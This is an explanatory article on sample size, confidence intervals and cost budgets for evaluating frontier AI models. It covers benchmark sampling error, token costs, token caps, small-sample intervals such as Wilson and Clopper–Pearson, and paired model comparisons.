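# Sample size and statistical confidence in evaluating expensive frontier AI models

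## What a test score estimates and how sampling error arises

To evaluate an AI model, evaluators give it a set of questions or tasks, as in an exam, then mark the answers and report a score, most often the percentage it got right. A benchmark is a set that many evaluators use so that they can compare models. Companies cite benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose one, and safety researchers run similar tests to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are usually also among the most expensive to run, and their scores may rest on a few dozen or a few hundred answers. With so few answers, a score could easily have come out several points higher or lower. Evaluators can estimate how many points with the same long-established statistics that pollsters use.

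### A small test

In a test of five programming problems, each problem is an item. One attempt by one model at one item is a trial, and several trials on the same item, each started afresh, are repeats. Evaluators run repeats because a language model produces its answers by a partly random process, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Current models often write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers count text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and bill the trace like the answer, so even a one-line answer can be expensive.

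Suppose that the evaluator runs four trials on every item, with these results:

| Item | Successes in 4 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100% |
| B | 4 | 100% |
| C | 3 | 75% |
| D | 1 | 25% |
| E | 0 | 0% |
| All | 12 of 20 | 60% |

The score is 60%. Counting successes over all 20 trials gives the same number as averaging the five item rates, as long as every item has the same number of repeats. Real tests have the same structure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* runs a set of 40 hard science problems five times each, a set of 66 command-line tasks three times each, and a set of 1,000 exam-style questions once. It generally pools repeated attempts into one success rate.

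The score would probably change if the evaluator ran the same 20 trials again, since the model solves items C and D only some of the time. It would also change if a colleague wrote five other problems of the same sort, because those would happen to be easier or harder for this model. So 60% is an estimate, and the evaluator has to decide what it estimates.

### Two targets

One possible target, the fixed-benchmark target, is the score the model would get on these five items if the evaluator ran each one a great many times. The other, the wider-population target, is the score the model would get on all items of the kind these five came from. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), where it calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

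On most tests, the choice of items is one source of luck in the score. Someone who reads that a model solved 60% of a set of programming problems usually wants to know how it will do on other programming problems, and a different set might have given a different score. On some tests, however, only the fixed items matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving theory test whose questions are public and a list of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems.

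Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its analysis on this second reading. It treats the items as if they were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible items. This makes an evaluation an experiment, so the methods that other sciences use to plan and analyse experiments apply. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of the same work, calls this population a "question universe" and describes the aim as measuring skill apart from the luck of which questions were drawn.

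A model's score depends partly on which questions are drawn, even if the model gives the same answer every time. Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions and a model that answers half of all such questions correctly and never changes its answers. The number it gets right still varies with the questions drawn, typically falling about five above or below 50.

### The standard error of a success rate

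Where the figure of five comes from is easiest to see in the simplest design, in which the evaluator draws n items at random and runs one trial on each. Let p be the model's success rate over the whole population of items. Write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An outcome is then 1 with probability p, and its average is p. It lies 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

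p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of successes in n trials has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root puts the result back into the units of the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, it is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points, the same as Wang's five questions in a hundred. Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed score instead.

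To get from here to an interval they rely on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent outcomes follows approximately the bell-shaped normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. (The approximation breaks down in small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%.) For a score of 50% it gives:

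| Items, one trial each | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 18 points | 32% to 68% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 40% to 60% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points | 46% to 54% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points | 47% to 53% |

The interval is widest at a score of 50%, and at 90% its half-width is three fifths as large. The bigger problem is that the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. At a score of 50%, an evaluator with 500 items would need 2,000 to reduce the half-width from 4.4 points to 2.2.

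The derivation also assumed that the items are independent draws, which is untrue of many tests. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, has 2,500 items, made up of 250 problems that each appear in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this dependence in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, where 9,622 reading questions share 588 passages, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34.

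### Two error bars from the same data

The formula p(1 − p)/n lumps together the luck in which items the evaluator drew and the luck in how the model did on each. To separate them, Miller writes the result of a trial as the model's own long-run success rate on that item plus a random remainder. For n items with K repeats each, the variance of the score is then

(variance between items + average variance within items / K) / n.

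Between-item variance measures how much the model's success rate differs from one item to another, and within-item variance measures how much its results on the same item vary between attempts. An evaluator needs both terms to estimate performance on the wider population of items. If the target is performance on the fixed benchmark, the error bar is smaller because the items don't change and the between-item variance is excluded.

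In the five-item test, the standard errors for the two targets differ greatly. The item rates of 100, 100, 75, 25 and 0% have a standard deviation of 45 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 20 points for the wider-population target. For the fixed-benchmark target, only the variation between repeats counts. Items A, B and E showed none, while C and D each have an estimated variance of 0.25 per trial, so the variance of the score is (0.25/4 + 0.25/4)/5² = 0.005 and its standard error is 7 points. Treating all 20 trials as separate items in the simple formula gives 11 points, which is wrong for both targets. Five items are far too few for any of these figures to be reliable, but the same arithmetic applies to a test of any size.

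Artificial Analysis' set of 40 problems, each repeated five times, is a more realistic case. If the model's success rates on the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as Miller assumes in a worked example, the variance between problems is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. The 95% interval is then about ±5.7 points for the model's average success rate on these 40 problems and about ±10.6 points for its average on all problems of this kind. More repeats would shrink the first interval towards zero, but they could not reduce the second below about ±8.9 points, because there would still be only 40 problems.

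NIST found the same gap in real results when it analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the simple formula gave intervals that were valid for the wider population of questions but much too wide for the fixed benchmark. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. This can happen because one model can be reliably better on these particular questions while the evidence that it is better at such questions in general remains weak. If an evaluator has run only one trial per item, they cannot separate the two parts of the variance. The simple formula is then the natural choice for the wider population, but its intervals are too wide for the fixed items.

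The wider-population interval is trustworthy only to the extent that the items resemble a random sample. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling of items, and 12.3% consisted entirely of conveniently available data. For example, if a benchmark takes its problems from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score will be a poor guide to how it handles awkward ones. A standard error accounts for chance in the sampling but not for bias in how the items were selected, and a larger sample selected the same way only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

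### Coverage, confidence and credibility

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method that produced it. If many evaluators each drew a fresh set of items and computed an interval the same way, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage. If a method meant to have 95% coverage has only 85%, its error bars are too short.

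Researchers check coverage by simulation, because the true value is unknown in a real test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, chose 100 true success rates for imaginary models, generated 200 sets of results from each rate at each of four sample sizes, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior, which describes what the analyst thought likely before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often mistakenly read confidence intervals the same way, for example by taking a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 70% to mean that the true score has a 95% chance of lying in that range.

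With a neutral prior, confidence and credible intervals are often nearly the same. For 60 successes on 100 items, the normal-approximation 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 70%. An analyst who starts by treating every true rate as equally likely gets a 95% credible interval of about 50% to 69%. If the analyst instead starts with a prior worth 100 earlier trials, 80 of them successes, because the model's predecessor scored 80%, the credible interval moves to roughly 63% to 76% and becomes a third narrower. This prior adds precision without extra trials if the new model is much like the old one, but if the new model's true rate is 60%, the interval excludes it. Because the stated 95% depends on the prior, there is reason to judge credible intervals by their coverage too, as Bowyer and colleagues did.

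### Error bars in practice

When Miller wrote in November 2024, the custom was to print the highest score in bold without statistical analysis. Miller named the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a recent exception. Bean and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review, where 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so Miller's proposals could have had little effect on this figure.

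Practice since then has been mixed. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, finds that the statistical tools exist but that adoption is uneven, and that evaluators still often treat models as if they gave the same answer every time. Error bars can also measure a different uncertainty from the one readers expect. Wang objects that the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, are based on the variation between runs over the same tasks. Such an interval suits the fixed-benchmark target but is too narrow for a reader who takes the score as a measure of general command-line skill.

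*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 rises in the top public score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, during 2025, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The two models tied for the lead scored 79.2%, and at that level the simple formula gives a 95% interval of ±3.6 points. Wang found that for most pairs of similar models on the same benchmark, with one attempt per task, the gap between the two scores is about as uncertain as either score alone. A gain of 0.8 points is therefore well within the margin of error. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours models that were lucky. Xu and colleagues estimated that this kind of luck had inflated the leaders' score by 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 rises were smaller than that.

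## What a trial costs and how many items a budget allows

Halving a margin of error takes four times as many trials. The extra trials may be cheap for short exam questions, but evaluators increasingly test models as agents, which work through long, multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a web browser. One such trial can cost hundreds of dollars, so the budget largely determines the sample size.

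### The parts of the bill

Token charges are usually the largest part of a trial's cost. Providers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. An agent reads far more than it writes because it rereads its earlier work at every step. If it takes 100 steps and writes 2,000 tokens at each, it writes 200,000 tokens in total and rereads almost 10 million.

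Providers cache recent text and charge less for rereading it. For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) lists prices per million tokens of $10 for input, $50 for output, $12.50 for writing to the cache and $0.25 for reading from it. At those prices, the 100-step trial costs about $109 without the cache and about $15 with it. A token count alone is therefore a poor guide to cost, and Artificial Analysis prices input, cached and output tokens separately to calculate a model's average cost per task.

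The evaluator also chooses the model's reasoning effort, for which Fable 5.1 has five settings. Over the firm's whole set of tests, it generated 13.1 million tokens and scored 58 at the lowest setting, and generated 143.7 million tokens and scored 66 at the highest.

Some tests also need expensive equipment. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, gives the example of MLE-Bench, in which an agent enters 75 machine learning competitions and has a graphics processor for 24 hours in each. One pass with OpenAI's o1-preview costs $5,500, of which about $2,700 goes to renting the processors. Grading can cost more than the attempt itself. In PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate 20 research papers, OpenAI's o1 used about $400 of tokens per paper. Grading the result costs $66 with a small model and about $830 with o1.

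Someone also has to check that the runs were sound. The same survey describes an airline customer-service test on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. On two other tests, faults in the computing environment affected roughly 40% of runs. An evaluator who reads only the final scores would miss both problems.

Human work is often the main cost of building a test. Experts write the tasks, and if the evaluator wants to compare models with people, other experts have to attempt them under a time limit. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, has only seven research tasks, each with a limit of eight hours, but its human baseline took 71 expert attempts. At an assumed $100 an hour, those attempts could cost nearly $57,000, while the processors for one pass by a model cost between $140 and $840. An evaluator can spread the human cost over many models, but only until the questions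 need replacing. When Artificial Analysis revised its tests in October 2026, it removed questions from its factual-knowledge test that had become too easy or were already public, and wrote new ones.

### The budget identity

For a test that already exists, these costs add up to

total cost = items × repeats × cost per trial + fixed costs.

A trial that uses 10 million tokens at an average price of $10 per million costs $100, so a $20,000 budget buys 200 trials if there are no fixed costs. The evaluator can run 200 items once each or 33 items six times each. The better choice depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate and how much the model's results vary between attempts. If preparing the computing environment and checking the runs costs $5,000, only 150 trials remain. For a new test, the evaluator must also pay for writing each item. At $100 of expert time per item, the full $20,000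 covers 100 items run once or 28 items run six times.

Combining the identity with the standard error of a success rate shows what a higher price does to precision. With one trial per item, a budget of B dollars after fixed costs and a cost of c dollars per trial, the number of trials is B/c, and the half-width of the 95% interval is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × c/B).

At a score of 50% and a budget of $20,000, the half-width is 0.7 points if a trial costs $1, 2.2 points at $10, 6.9 points at $100 and 22 points at $1,000. A hundredfold rise in the cost of a trial makes the interval ten times as wide. If caching cuts the cost of a trial from $109 to $15, the same budget buys about seven times as many trials, and the interval shrinks by almost two thirds.

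Real test suites follow this pattern. In the current version of Artificial Analysis' index, models answer 3,000 short factual questions once each. They get three attempts at each of the 132 tasks in the software test and the 70 in the scientific research test. They get one attempt at each of the 91 business tasks, which allow an agent up to 500 steps per task.

### What evaluators have paid

In 2025 Artificial Analysis ran seven popular benchmarks on o1, an early reasoning model, and on GPT-4o, which answers without a reasoning trace. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news summary, evaluating o1 cost $2,767 and produced more than 44 million tokens, while evaluating GPT-4o cost $109 and produced about 5.5 million. o1 therefore used about eight times as many tokens, at about three times the cost per token. Not every reasoning model was that expensive to evaluate; the smaller o1-mini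 cost $141.

Later cost figures come from two news reports by The Decoder on the firm's index, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* and *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

| Date | Model | Tokens | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 5.5 million | $109 |
| 2025 | o1 | 44 million | $2,767 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 million | $892 |
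| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 130 million | $2,304 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | not given | $4,970 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | not given | $9,940 |

The tests changed between these dates, so the table mixes the effect of more expensive models with that of harder tests. The effect of the tests is clearer in the costs for a single model, Fable 5.1, which cost $2.72 per task at its second-highest effort setting in September 2026. In October the firm moved to a new version of the index with harder agent tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page now lists $10.85 per task for the same setting. The model's token prices had not changed, so nearly all of the fourfold rise must come from the new mix of tasks and how the firm weights them.

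*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), which describes a shared system for testing agents, reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. The logs hold 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run, a small fraction of what the longest tests now use.

Costs vary widely around the average. One pass through GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). On a web-browsing test, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recalculated the leaderboard's costs after more runs had been added and found a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight of the benchmarks. Most of this money paid for a single attempt per task. Eight attempts per task would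 have raised the original $40,000 to about $320,000.

### Token caps and the ability they hide

Evaluators can make trials cheaper by capping the number of tokens and counting runs that reach the cap as failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied how this affects scores in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks from five benchmarks covering command-line work, software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert exam questions.

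The team allowed each trial 5 to 30 million tokens. Within a trial, a model could replace earlier working text with a summary when the text grew too long, and it could submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted every task ten times, but only five of those attempts included feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right. To limit the number of trials, the team used at most 100 tasks per benchmark and only 12 in mathematics, which still came to nearly 24,000 trials. The team also used earlier AISI results for 71 hacking challenges, capped at 50 million tokens, and for one simulated attack on a computer network, capped at 100 million. At $10 per million tokens, a trial that used all 100 million would cost $1,000.

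A low token cap reduced scores much more on some tests than on others. In mathematics, raising the cap from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7 points, and on the exam questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million increased the average by 11.9. Both gains varied greatly between models, and the mathematics figure comes from 12 problems. The gain was 0.3 points in both medicine and software engineering, but the usual limit in software engineering was already about 16 million tokens. Scores on command-line work rose only 1.3 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, but all six models were still improving when they reached the cap.

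Part of the gain comes from the scoring rule. A trial counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model could not tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. More reasoning doesn't always help either, since higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of Kapoor and Stroebl's runs. AISI believes extra tokens help most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code.

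In hacking, for example, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of its tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some only with as many as 50 million. AISI also compared token use with human working time on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens by any model. Tasks that take people longer also took more tokens, with a lot of scatter. As a rough guide, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

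It describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. The figures fit better if the exponent describes how human time grows with tokens, in which case going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task multiplies the tokens by between 60 and about 350. If it described how tokens grow with human time, the multiplier would be at most 60, which is too little to get from thousands of tokens to millions. An evaluator planning a budget from these numbers should expect an estimate accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

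A token cap cuts off long tasks first because they need more tokens. The simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Caps also distort estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete at a given success rate. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

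### More trials or longer ones

A low token cap lets a budget cover more trials but understates what the model can do. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 40% of tasks within 2 million tokens, 50% within 10 million and 55% within 50 million, and that the evaluator wants to estimate the 55% figure. For simplicity, assume that tokens cost $10 per million and that every trial uses its full allowance. The typical overall error is √(bias² + standard error²).

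| Token cap | Trials for $20,000 | Bias | Standard error | Overall error | Overall error with $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1,000 | −15 points | 1.5 points | 15.1 points | 15.0 points |
| 10 million | 200 | −5 points | 3.5 points | 6.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 50 million | 40 | 0 | 7.9 points | 7.9 points | 2.5 points |

With $20,000, the middle cap has the smallest overall error, even though its score is biased. With $200,000, the highest cap is clearly best. Under the 2-million cap, the extra $180,000 barely reduces the overall error. The 95% interval narrows to about one point either side of 40%, but the score the evaluator wants to measure is 15 points away. More trials don't reduce that bias, because they all stop at the same cap.

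A long trial does at least contain the shorter ones. If the evaluator records when each success came, a single set of runs gives the score at every lower cap, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing that whole curve. To see whether a curve has levelled off, they compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, then convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens:

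(score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

They regard growth as weak when the score rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in the allowance. This check needs many trials, because with 200, a single success in the second half of the allowance adds half a point to the score. That is equivalent to 1.7 points per tenfold increase, which is already above the threshold.

AISI has also suggested looking for the token cap that minimizes the cost per success. This cost is high when the cap is so low that few runs succeed. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Choosing the cap this way is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it can still be too low for the hardest tasks, which may be the ones a safety evaluator cares about most.

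### Waiting for prices to fall

An evaluator who finds these bills too high could wait for prices to fall. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold per year. Across the tests and score levels it examined, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI's 2026 estimate that prices fall 13-fold per year for models that score at least 81.25% on the science test GPQA Diamond. If the cost of the $100 trial fell at that rate, it would be under $8 after a year. The $20,000 would then buy 2,600 trials instead of 200, and the half-width at a score of 50% would drop from 6.9 points to 1.9.

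However, these figures measure the price of reaching a given score, and much of the fall comes from newer models. The price of any one model may hardly change. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it cut the price of cached text but kept input and output prices the same, and the new model cost 20% more per task because it wrote more. Someone who waits a year will probably be able to run cheaper trials, but on a different model with similar ability. The 13-fold figure also comes from multiple-choice questions, and the cost of long agent tasks may fall at a different rate.

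Testing the newest models does not necessarily become cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, is that harder tasks often need more steps, which must be paid for each time a model does the task.

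A company that wants to know whether a model is good enough for routine work can wait for testing to get cheaper, since it can also wait to buy. Tests meant to warn of a dangerous ability have to be run earlier, because by the time the ability is cheap to test, it is also cheap to use. In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier argued that a capability becomes cheap and widely available soon after it first appears, so it should be measured while it is still expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* adds that rapid release cycles leave evaluators less time for testing, even as the tests get longer.

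Cottier expected thorough and timely evaluation to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. At $100 a trial, $2 million would pay for 20,000 trials, or 200 for each of ten models on each of ten tests.

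## Intervals, comparisons and upper bounds from few trials

At $100 a trial, $2,000 buys 20 trials. Suppose a model succeeds on 18 of 20 items, each drawn at random and run once. The score is 90%, its standard error is 6.7 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 77% to 103%, which includes impossible success rates. If the model succeeds on all 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 successes can't prove that the model never fails. The normal approximation causes both results, and statisticians developed better intervals in the 1920s and 1930s.

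### Three better intervals

Write k for the number of successes in n trials, s = k/n for the score and z for 1.96. The normal interval uses the standard error at the observed score, which is too small when the score happens to land near 0 or 100%. Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 instead contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, using the standard error that p itself implies:

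|s − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(ns(1 − s) + z²/4)/(n + z²).

Since z² is close to 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the success rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data. For 18 successes in 20 trials, that is 20/24, or 83%, and the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

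The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. For 20 successes in 20, the lower end L satisfies L²⁰ = 0.025, so L is 83%. In general, software finds the ends as quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

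lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

When k is 0 the lower end is 0, and when k is n the upper end is 100%.

A Bayesian analyst can start with a flat prior, which treats every true rate as equally likely. After k successes and n − k failures, the posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles form a 95% credible interval.

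| Method | 18 successes in 20 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 68% to 99% | 83% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 70% to 97% | 84% to 99.9% |

The three better methods give nearly the same results, and all of them show that 20 trials establish little. A model that passes all 20 could still have a failure rate of one in seven.

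### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on 80,000 simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, with true success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. For each test they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. They also included the bootstrap, in which the analyst redraws items from the observed results many times (here 10,000) and uses the spread of the resulting scores as the interval.

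In small samples, the normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should have. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the stated level at every size, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. The paper plots coverage as curves, but an exact calculation for the same set-up gives coverage for the normal 95% interval of about 50% with 3 items, 77% with 10, 87% with 30 and 92% with 100.

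The comparison favours the Beta interval because its flat prior is the same distribution that generated the true rates, which makes its average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Beta intervals were then too wide in the smallest samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded as the number of items grew.

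Averages also hide how much coverage depends on the true rate. These are exact figures for 95% intervals from 20 items:

| True success rate | Normal | Wilson | Beta, flat prior | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 90% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| 95% | 64% | 92% | 92% | 98% |

When the true rate is 95%, the normal interval fails mainly because the model gets a perfect score on 20 items 36% of the time, which produces an interval with no width. The Wilson interval's coverage also falls slightly below 95% here. The exact interval suits evaluators who need a guarantee that coverage never drops below 95%, but it is wider.

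Later work reached the same conclusion about the normal interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations with 10 to 250 cases that the normal interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for computer-use agents, even with as few as three runs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chose Wilson for pass-or-fail scores after simulating tests of fewer than 100 items, but the accompanying software does not report any statistics below 15 items. With three runs, a Wilson interval may have the right coverage but still be too wide to be useful. For two successes in three runs, it is 21% to 94%.

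### Where Bowyer and Miller disagree

Miller recommends the normal interval, but assumes a large number of questions and advises that new tests should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but warn in their paper's title against using it with fewer than a few hundred, so the two papers disagree less than that title suggests. Neither recommends the bootstrap for a simple average. Miller considers it unnecessary, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow.

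Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to analyze tests with tens to a few hundred items. Miller applies the normal formulas to one example with 164 programming problems and another with 198 questions, and sets no minimum size. Bowyer and colleagues would use a Wilson or Beta interval for both examples, since these are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. For related items and for comparisons of two models on few items, Miller adapts the normal formula, while Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian models.

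For a single score on 164 items, the choice between the normal and Wilson intervals often matters little. With 137 successes, the normal interval is 78% to 89% and the Wilson interval is 77% to 88%. But with 161 successes, the normal interval is 96% to 100.2% and the Wilson interval is 95% to 99%. The normal approximation requires enough occurrences of the rarer outcome, not just enough items, and three failures are too few. Frontier models often score above 95% on older tests, so an evaluator can have this problem even with several hundred items.

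### Comparing two models

Evaluators usually want to know whether one model is better than another, which takes more data than measuring either one. Suppose that the true success rates are 70% and 75%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test that would wrongly report a difference between equal models 5% of the time. If each model gets its own random set of items, the number needed per model is

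n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25)/0.05² ≈ 1,250.

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. At $100 a trial, the two models together would cost $250,000.

Running both models on the same items is cheaper. Some items are hard for both models and others are easy for both, and these shared effects cancel when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other on each item. If r is the correlation between the two models' results, the variance of the difference on one item is

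0.21 + 0.1875 − 2r√(0.21 × 0.1875).

With r = 0.5, this is about half the unpaired value, so about 625 shared items are enough. If someone has already run one of the models on those items and kept the results, the evaluator only has to pay for about 625 new trials.

A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic for single trials. In one of Miller's examples, 0.5 is the correlation between the models' long-run success rates on each question, and chance within each trial weakens the correlation between single results. If the long-run rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the correlation falls to one sixth for single pass-or-fail results, and the evaluator would need about 1,040 shared items to tell a 70% success rate from a 75% one.

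The same issue affects Miller's advice to have at least 1,000 questions. It comes from a calculation that 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point gap if the evaluator can read off the model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. For a model that reasons at length before answering, the evaluator sees only whether each answer was right. Adding the within-question variance from another of Miller's examples raises the requirement to about 3,900.

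An evaluator with a small budget can turn the formula round and ask how large a difference the test could detect. For models that score around 70%, with 80% power:

| Items | Separate items for each model | Shared items, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 13 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 4 points |

A test of 50 items will miss most real differences between frontier models of similar ability. Two models may be ten points apart even when such a test shows no significant difference between them.

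### Analysing a paired result

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 50 items. Both solve 26, neither solves 12, only A solves 9 and only B solves 3. A scores 70% and B scores 58%. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval of −7 to +31 points for the difference.

In a paired analysis, the evidence about which model is better comes from the 12 items on which they disagree. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be equally likely to favour either one, so McNemar's test calculates how often 12 fair coin tosses would split 9 to 3 or more unevenly. The exact version gives a p-value of 0.15. The mid-p version, which Arawjo recommends for small samples, counts the observed split at half weight and gives 0.09. A's lead of 12 points on 50 items is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

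For an interval, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary item to each side of the disagreement. If only A solves b items and only B solves c, the estimated difference is d = (b − c)/(n + 2), and the interval is

d ± 1.96 × √(((b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − d²)/(n + 2)).

In the example it runs from −2 to +25 points, about 10 points narrower than the unpaired interval.

Bowyer and colleagues found that their own Bayesian method for paired results had much better coverage in small samples than the normal and bootstrap methods. In Arawjo's simulations, which covered a wider range of methods, the Bonett-Price method had fewer false alarms and better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method, which also deteriorated beyond about 125 items. No bootstrap method reached its stated coverage on paired pass-or-fail data, even with 100 items. The newer recommendation to use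 Bonett-Price for paired results is better supported, and the formula is simple enough for a spreadsheet.

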